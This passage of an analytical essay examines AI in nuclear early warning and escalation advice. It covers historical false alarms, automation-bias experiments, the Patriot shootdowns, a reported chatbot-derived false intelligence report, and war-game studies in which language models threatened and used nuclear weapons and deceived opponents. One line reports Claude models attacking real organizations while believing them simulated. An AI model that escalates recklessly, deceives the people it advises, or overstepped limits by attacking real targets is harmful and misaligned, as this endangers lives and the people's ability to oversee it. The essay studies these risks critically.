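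Computers compare each heat signal with those of earlier missile launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. A system that ignored every doubtful signal might miss an attack, so the operators accept many false indications and sort through them. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers at the American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about unthreatening signals and changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. They went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers, only four times. They had never held the final kind of conference, which includes the president.

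In one of the four cases, the missiles were real. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and the projection of where one of them might land was unusual. The sensors had worked, and the officers had to decide what the launch meant.

AI could be used at several points in this process. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could match heat signals to known missiles or recognize when a sensor is broken. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts miss. Agahi thinks AI may be good at detecting launches but worse at judging whether a launch is an attack, because that depends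 on political and military context.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

At three in the morning on November 9, 1979, a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, a former colleague, tells the story in his memoir, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes alongside declassified documents.

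Software simulating a Soviet attack had reached the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

On June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that NORAD used to send messages to other command posts had caused the false alarm. NORAD tested the lines by constantly transmitting reports of zero missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

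Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognized the error within minutes because the satellites and radars that sent data directly to them showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attack data differed between command posts. The fault recurred on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Engineers had changed a program after the first alarm to detect a repeat of the error, but it did not do so immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

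In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American attack. The usual explanation is that it mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to establish, because his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. But relations between the two countries were very bad that year, and his superiors might have been easier to convince than Petrov.

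After the June alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there would probably be more, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. But according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The Soviet training launch had taken place less than three months before the faulty chip caused its first alarm, so such a coincidence was not a remote possibility. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of 1985 testimony by Congress's auditing agency, notes that false reports continued after NORAD addressed the known causes.

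### How much to believe an alarm

Sagan's point about tension has a mathematical basis in Bayes' rule, which shows how much new evidence should change a belief. Let p be the probability of an attack before the alarm, d the probability that the system detects a real attack, and f the probability that it raises an alarm when there is no attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

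The top line is the number of real alarms, and the bottom line is the number of all alarms. Suppose the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 occasions when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack on each occasion is one in a million, then 100 million occasions would include about 100 attacks, of which 99 would cause alarms. The occasions without an attack would cause about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

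If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a hundred and the system's accuracy stayed the same, a million occasions would include 10,000 attacks. The system would give 9,900 real alarms and only 99 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be real.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 | The same, with a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
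|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

The same error is therefore far more dangerous in a crisis, because officers have much less reason to dismiss it. For a leader who will fire only if at least 80 percent sure that an attack is under way, a single alarm from the less accurate system is enough if the chance of an attack beforehand was about one in 2,500. If fear of losing the country's missiles lowers the threshold to 50 percent, as in the earlier crisis model, a prior chance of one in 10,000 is enough.

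The prior chance is also a guess, and frightened people may guess badly. If the true chance is one in a million but leaders think it is one in a hundred, they will be 99 percent sure that an alarm is real when it is almost certainly false. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, because the other side will be moving its forces and officers may be reacting to weaker evidence, as in Schelling's spiral of fear. Even if the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to one in 1,000, leaders who put the prior chance at one in a hundred would still think an alarm was 91 percent likely to be real.

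AI that cuts the false-alarm rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would remove nine out of ten false alarms and give officers good reason to take the remaining alarms more seriously. But if officers wrongly believe the rate has fallen this far, and the prior chance of an attack is one in 10,000, they will be 91 percent sure that an alarm is real when the actual chance is about 50 percent.

### Two sensors and one model

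The usual protection against false alarms is to wait for a different sensor to confirm the warning. If satellites and radars each have a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same occasion only once in 100 million. Even if the prior chance of an attack were one in a million, an alarm from both would be about 99 percent likely to be real.

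This protection largely disappears if the sensors share a source of error. If half of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, the chance that a joint alarm is real falls from 99 percent to about 2 percent. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, the chance falls to 49 percent.

A single AI model that reads both sensors could be a shared cause of this kind. If it has been trained to treat a certain cloud reflection as a launch, it may then interpret a weak radar echo as the same missile, and officers will see what looks like confirmation from two sources. Combining the data helps when the missile is real, because each source makes the other easier to interpret, but it also makes the two interpretations depend on each other. Using a separate model for each sensor would help less if both had been trained on the same simulated attacks. An enemy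 who could deceive the shared model could also corrupt both readings at once.

The faulty chip of 1980 was similarly in equipment that carried NORAD's messages to all the other command posts. Officers there could check those messages only because the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent them data directly. Data from the other sensors reached them only through NORAD. An officer who saw only an AI model's combined assessment would have no such check.

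One change made in 1980 would also suit command posts that use AI. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. After the June alarms, it told the officer that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds. A command post could keep a display of sensor data that does not pass through the AI model, and ask someone to judge those data before seeing the model's conclusion. This would take time, which is scarce when a submarine may have launched the missiles.

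### Measuring errors without real attacks

A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is much easier to assume than to demonstrate. Peacetime recordings are in principle good evidence, because nobody was attacking and every alarm must be false. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent cases without a false alarm, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 5 percent. At one case a day, collecting them would take about 82 years. Sensors take readings much more often than that, but two readings a second apart share the same weather and equipment, so they provide little more evidence than one. Peacetime recordings are also weak evidence of how often the system would err in a crisis.

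Detection is harder to measure. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of burning rocket engines, but there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would therefore have to train warning software on simulated data, which makes flaws more likely. A simulation reflects what its designers expect an enemy to do, so software could recognize every simulated attack and still miss a real one that began in an unexpected way.

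A model trained on simulated attacks could also be too easily convinced by an alarm that resembles them. The 1979 alarm was a simulated attack, so such a model would probably have judged it genuine. The officers in 1980 had an easier case, because the random twos looked nothing like the attack they expected. Hart and Goldwater worried that comparing an alarm with the expected attack could fail too, and asked whether the officers would have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

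### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Because tests cannot rule out errors, every proposal to use AI in early warning depends on people to catch them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, could make people worse at catching these errors. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this bias in 1999. They asked 80 students to perform tasks on a simple flight simulator, such as watching gauges and pressing a button when one entered a danger zone. Half the students had a computer aid that signaled when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

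The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions during six others. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, and only one student followed none. A glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

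They did this even though they underestimated the aid. On average they thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was right 94 percent of the time. People seem able to doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it in a particular case. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the same behavior in professional pilots. In a simulated flight, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other ways to check for a fire. Afterward they said on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

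In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it, so the experiment does not show that people are better off without a machine. Students with the aid did worse only when it failed. Such failures are a small part of ordinary work, but they matter most in a nuclear false alarm.

In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies for automation bias on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, and telling students that they must check all had no measurable effect. Explaining the bias to students reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the aid missed. The result for pairs is discouraging for nuclear forces, which often rely on two people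 checking each other. But the second student was also doing multiplication problems, so a second officer with no other task might be more useful.

### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating Patriot, an American air-defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the aircraft as incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to study each target.

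The war turned out differently. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 flights, but missiles were so rare that these two errors made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. Nuclear early warning has the same problem in a more extreme form, since its systems have detected a great many harmless events and no attacks.

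Automation bias was only part of the cause. The electronic system that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and some batteries had little contact with other units that could have corrected them. The Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. Its recommendation to give operators more control would help only if they had better information than the software did.

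### Who trusts the machine too much?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowing about AI makes people more careful with it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then received advice that they believed came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

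Of the participants who knew least about AI, 20 percent changed their answer after the AI's advice. The figure peaked at 25 percent among those who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge causing overconfidence. But they measured how often people changed their answers, not how often this was a mistake, so their results are weaker evidence about who defers too much than about who defers at all. In the practice rounds, the average participant got 2.65 out of five right, hardly better than guessing, so accepting advice was often reasonable.

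In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets.

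The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, so skill may not explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training makes people more careful with AI. That is plausible, but they did not assign anyone to receive the training, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when a machine raises no alarm, the error that Skitka's training did nothing to prevent.

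Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would suggest that distrust is the more common problem. But the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, so some of the trials counted as rejections may be ones where the participant had already given the right answer and kept it.

Cadets classifying pictures for a few extra course points are in a very different situation from officers who believe that missiles may arrive in 20 minutes. The officers might check more carefully because of the stakes, or less carefully because they have so little time.

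### A better machine can let more errors through

The number of errors that go uncaught depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often the person checking it notices. Suppose one report in 100 is wrong and officers catch 90 percent of the errors. One report in 1,000 is then wrong and uncaught. Suppose a better machine makes only one error in 500 reports, but officers have come to trust it and catch just 30 percent of its errors. Then 1.4 reports in 1,000 are wrong and uncaught, even though the machine makes a fifth as many errors.

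Officers would have to catch at least half of the better machine's errors for the combination to be at least as safe as before. If the machine's error rate fell below one in 1,000, the combination would be safer than before even if the officers caught none of its errors. A more accurate machine therefore increases the danger only if people relax faster than the machine improves.

How much people relax is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Students in Skitka's experiment rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions from an aid that was right 94 percent of the time. But none of these studies measured a fall from 90 to 30 percent, and trained warning officers may do better.

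Lack of practice is one reason to expect officers to get somewhat worse at catching errors. An officer who reviews ten reports per shift would see an error about once in ten shifts with the old machine and once in 50 with the new one. Commanders could insert false reports to keep officers alert, but they would have to use separate equipment, because simulated data in a live warning system caused the alarm of 1979. A government might also respond to better software by employing fewer officers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that this could leave nobody to doubt the next alarm as Petrov did.

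### The case for using AI anyway

The same article makes the opposing case. Software that recognizes a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, making them less likely to rely on a first impression. If AI cut the time needed to assess a warning from four minutes to one, a president with three minutes to decide would instead have six. In 1979, the correction reached Brzezinski one minute before he would have called the president.

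Leaders would have to wait for part of that time, because better software can analyze a radar signal faster but cannot make the radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The extra minutes are most valuable if leaders use them to wait for this independent evidence from radar. A government that plans to launch on warning may be tempted to prepare its own missiles instead.

AI could also expose false alarms directly. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past alarms and that software can look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault. A program that compared the displays at all the command posts in June 1980 would have found the contradictions at once. Such a program seems safer than one that identifies attacks, because it raises doubts that people can investigate. But it could do harm if it labeled a real attack a false alarm, especially if the target country's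 missiles would not survive the attack.

People also make terrible mistakes when automation bias is not involved. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If an AI system correctly identified an alarm as false during a crisis, frightened officers might reject that too. Geist and Lohn thought an AI adviser could make nuclear crises safer by reducing human error, provided someone had first proven it effective.

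These arguments make a good case for AI that looks for faults and shows people evidence more quickly, but a weaker one for replacing independent displays with a single assessment or reducing the number of people on watch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that militaries will be cautious because they want their systems to work and they test them strictly. The Patriot case gives reason to doubt this, because the system's identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

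### What tests would have to show

A useful test would compare officers using the AI with officers using the existing system, because even very accurate software can make the warning system as a whole worse. It would measure how many errors get past both the software and the people, and how often different sensors or models are wrong at the same time. The test cases should include broken equipment, unusual weather, real missile tests and attacks designed by people who had no part in training the model. Any major update would require new tests, because it could introduce different errors.

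Testing the people realistically is the hardest part. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one report in 1,000 is wrong and uncaught, testers would need about 3,000 independent reports with no such failure. If the machine errs once in 500 reports, those 3,000 would contain only about six errors for the officers to catch. Testers could add errors to learn faster, but officers who see errors every day will be more alert than officers who see one every few months. A short test with many errors is therefore likely to overstate the share of errors that officers would catch in normal service.

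NTI wants governments to conduct periodic, independent "fail-safe reviews" to keep nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed, that human judgment would remain central, and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. NTI argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

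NTI also considers it insufficient to ask whether a person makes the final decision, because AI may already have shaped the intelligence and warnings that person relies on. A review of early warning would therefore have to trace where each display gets its data and check whether an officer could still catch the model's errors. Such reviews are easier to adopt than an inspection agreement because states could keep the results from their rivals, but a secret review would do little to reassure anyone else.

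Independent review matters because officials tend to explain failures narrowly. Sagan observed that they blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a person loading the wrong tape, and were reluctant to admit that parts of the command system were badly designed. Reviewers would need access to secret test results and the authority to delay a system that failed. Otherwise, a government could ignore their findings, as happened with the findings from the Army's exercises with Patriot.

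## AI advice on escalation

An early-warning system has to detect whether missiles are on their way. In most crises, leaders would have more time but harder questions to answer, such as what an enemy mobilization means or whether a threat would stop it. A decision-support system is software that gives people assessments, forecasts or recommendations but does not act itself. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise and still go to war because its leaders followed bad advice from a decision-support system.

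### Four kinds of help

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a decision to use nuclear weapons as the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems. Leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, or only minutes if they plan to launch on warning. AI could help them in four ways during this process, and each allows a different kind of mistake.

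| Kind of help | What a leader might ask | How an error could cause escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing information | What has the enemy done since this morning? | The summary calls an exercise a mobilization, and the leader mobilizes in response |
| Forecasting the response | What will the enemy do if we raise our alert level? | The forecast is that the enemy will back down, but it raises its own alert level |
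| Generating options | What could we do? | The list omits a private message to the enemy, and the leader chooses among strikes |
| Recommending an option | Which is best? | The software favors a nuclear threat, and nobody has time to examine why |

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. If each step has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error across the four steps is about 19 percent. If a single model performs all four steps, its errors will tend to be correlated, as they would be if it interpreted the data from two warning sensors.

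### The Chinese ship

A summarizing error has already set a military operation in motion. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

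*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

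The story rests on anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge because China might only have protested a boarding. Still, the error progressed far before someone caught it, even though no machine controlled a weapon. The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, because it removed the signs that the finding had come from a chatbot.

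### Forecasts, options and recommendations

A forecasting error would be harder to catch, because officials can check a ship's manifest but not an enemy's future decisions. Like warning software, a forecasting model has to learn mostly from peacetime data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key obstacle to ensuring that AI is safe for nuclear decisions.

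A bad forecast can cause the event it predicts and so appear correct. Suppose the enemy has no plan to disperse its launchers, but a model predicts that it will do so tomorrow. The leader disperses their own launchers today, and the enemy sees this and does the same. The forecast now looks correct, and the leader has more reason to trust the next one. If that one wrongly predicts an attack, the leader may strike first.

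When an AI lists options, its errors are mostly omissions. Leaders can question the plans it lists, but they may never think of one it left out. Recommendations raise a further problem because they depend on values as well as facts. To rank a nuclear threat above a concession, a model has to weigh an ally's security against a risk of mass death, even if no one has told it how. Automation bias already inclines officials to accept a recommendation, and they will also have to explain themselves if they overrule it and things go badly.

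### Language models as wartime leaders

Researchers have studied AI advice on escalation mostly by putting language models into invented crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models run fictional countries. Jensen and colleagues report that most of the models escalated, that their sudden escalations followed no reliable pattern, and that a few games ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

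In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a longer game as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline set by the scenario.

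On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a big enough lead won the game. The program sometimes made a nuclear-level action more severe than the player intended, and notified only that player that it was an accident.

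| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached strategic nuclear threats. The share of games in which nuclear weapons were actually used may be lower than 95 percent, because Payne counts every action at or above the tactical level, including threats to attack the enemy's homeland.

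All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom worked as intended. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions and 18 percent of those at the tactical level or above.

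Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's bluffs might conceal a real strike, but still predicted none. The models' forecasts were usually fairly accurate, so a test of average accuracy would not have shown how poor they were on the turns that decided the games.

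Payne concludes that the models reason about credibility, reputation and deception in ways that strategists would recognize, but that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline meant that restraint would lead to defeat. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, but either way, a model that looks safe without a deadline should also be tested under one.

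### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested advice more directly. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and extra sentences. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

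The share of escalation responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9 percent, but also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 percent, a combination that an average level of aggression would hide.

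The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know that the next answer might be different. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model supported it.

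Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single run shows little about a model and that behavior in one area does not carry over to another. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. They oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions and are nearly as cautious about using them for advice, because they consider answers that change on repetition an unsound basis for high-stakes choices.

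Later models seem better at strategy than those of 2024, but not reliably less prone to escalate. Payne writes that the models in Lamparth's study could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The models in Payne's games could, and they largely described each other's habits correctly, but later models are still inconsistent. The experiments' rules differ too much to show whether models have become more or less likely to use nuclear weapons.

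### How far to trust the games

The rules of Payne's game explain part of the violence. Players gained territory by acting more forcefully than their opponent, so escalating was often the way to win, and conceding brought a player closer to defeat. The game treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. If only one player reached it, that player could win, as GPT-5.2 did against Gemini. In reality, an enemy with a second-strike capability would retaliate, so the game left out much of what makes nuclear weapons deter.

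The scenarios also included cues about how a leader should behave. One fictional ruler had a reputation for unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk, so it is not very surprising that models in that role talked about the advantages of seeming unpredictable. Claude once cited the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again" to argue for pressing its advantage. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its distinctive habits. That is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but not that they would be just as aggressive without those cues.

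Small changes in wording can also affect what models recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

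Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all models, nuclear recommendations averaged 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This need not be an error, since a good adviser should take a country's doctrine into account. Some states do threaten early nuclear use, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the models sometimes mentioned that promise when advising China. But an adviser that expects North Korea to make nuclear threats could also exaggerate the likelihood of such threats when advising an American president.

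A model may escalate more freely in a simulation than it would in reality because no one dies in a simulation. The same is true of people in war games. But a model that is reckless only in simulations could still be dangerous if it mistook a real crisis for a simulated one. Claude models made a similar mistake in Anthropic's hacking exercises, where they attacked real organizations while treating them as simulated.

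Neither of the 2026 studies had human participants, so they cannot show whether people would have done better. Lamparth's study did include human experts, but it compared them with older models, in a crisis without nuclear options. Payne's sample is also small. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, but a model with a 19 percent chance of doing so in each appearance would still avoid it all 14 times about 5 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced those in both 2026 studies.

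Playing a leader may be quite different from advising one. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of Payne's games with deadlines, which lasted roughly 11 turns. Part of this contrast comes from the number of decisions. A player with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 20 percent of 11-turn games. The rest must come from the role, the rules, the scenario or the way each study counted nuclear use, and the two experiments do not show how much each contributed.

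A multiple-choice test can also make an adviser look more extreme or less inventive than it is. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the escalation prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all subjects, the alternatives that the models offered tended to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Neither experiment measured whether leaders decide better with an AI adviser than without one, which matters most.

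### Leaders' blind spots

A more accurate and consistent adviser would not solve every problem. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) argues that existing AI can lead to catastrophe by worsening ordinary weaknesses in human judgment. The first is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. The second is that people focused on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, can neglect remote consequences, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation.

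*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city could end the war sooner and without further American troop deaths. Of those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Of those told that it would kill two million, 20 times as many, 27.6 percent preferred it, a drop of only four percentage points.

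The participants then reconsidered with both strikes on the list. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 percent. Killing 100,000 people seemed more acceptable when compared with killing two million. Some of the fall is to be expected, since a less deadly strike could now achieve the same goal. The rise is more worrying for designers of software that generates options, because a longer list of nuclear plans might make nuclear use more attractive even if every plan on it is accurate. Slovic and Lin have a similar concern about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options.

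AI can give officials more information, faster. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation. More reports may not help the official. Reading 200 of them at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and the official might have only 20. A summary would save time, but the official would have to trust the model's choice of what to leave out.

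Pogrebna and Paul also report, in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, that human judgment and AI can reinforce risk instead of reducing it. They identify seven biases particularly relevant to nuclear crises, including the illusion of control. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds that many leaders of new nuclear powers face few institutional constraints, which gives their personal biases more influence. Such a leader could also replace an AI adviser whose advice kept contradicting their views.

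The weak point in Slovic and Lin's argument is that the survey did not involve AI. It shows that people can judge badly even with accurate numbers, but not that AI makes their judgment worse. The participants were also ordinary citizens answering a questionnaire, and officials with real responsibility might choose differently. Even so, their answers are a reason not to assume that people are more restrained than AI. Almost a third of one group preferred a nuclear attack on a city, while language models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of their answers to other scenarios. The questions are too different for a fair comparison, but a fair comparison might not show that people are more restrained.

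### What an adviser could do well

The opposing case, that AI advice could help, starts from the same human weaknesses. If leaders forget remote consequences when they are frightened, software could remind them. It could compare each nuclear plan with the best non-nuclear alternative and estimate the deaths from famine as well as from the explosions. It could also search the intelligence for evidence against the leader's preferred explanation, which subordinates may avoid doing because it is bad for their careers.

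RAND's experts took seriously the possibility that decision aids might help commanders make much better-informed choices about nuclear strikes, or catastrophically wrong ones if an adversary fed the aids corrupted data (Government Executive, 2018). There is little direct evidence that such aids would improve commanders' choices. As in early warning, the safest software is probably the kind that raises doubts people can check, such as whether the activity they are seeing is an annual exercise.

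Simulation is a promising use of AI because it can take place long before a crisis. Payne notes that models can play thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be too expensive with human experts. The models could test a deterrence plan or an alliance commitment, provided that researchers first establish where they reason like people.

A war plan might assume that one small nuclear strike will make the enemy stop. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 18 percent of actions at or above that level. The rules rewarded fighting on, so the rate for a real enemy could be different. Still, the result gives planners a reason to explain why their enemy would behave differently, and they may discover that they had only assumed it would.

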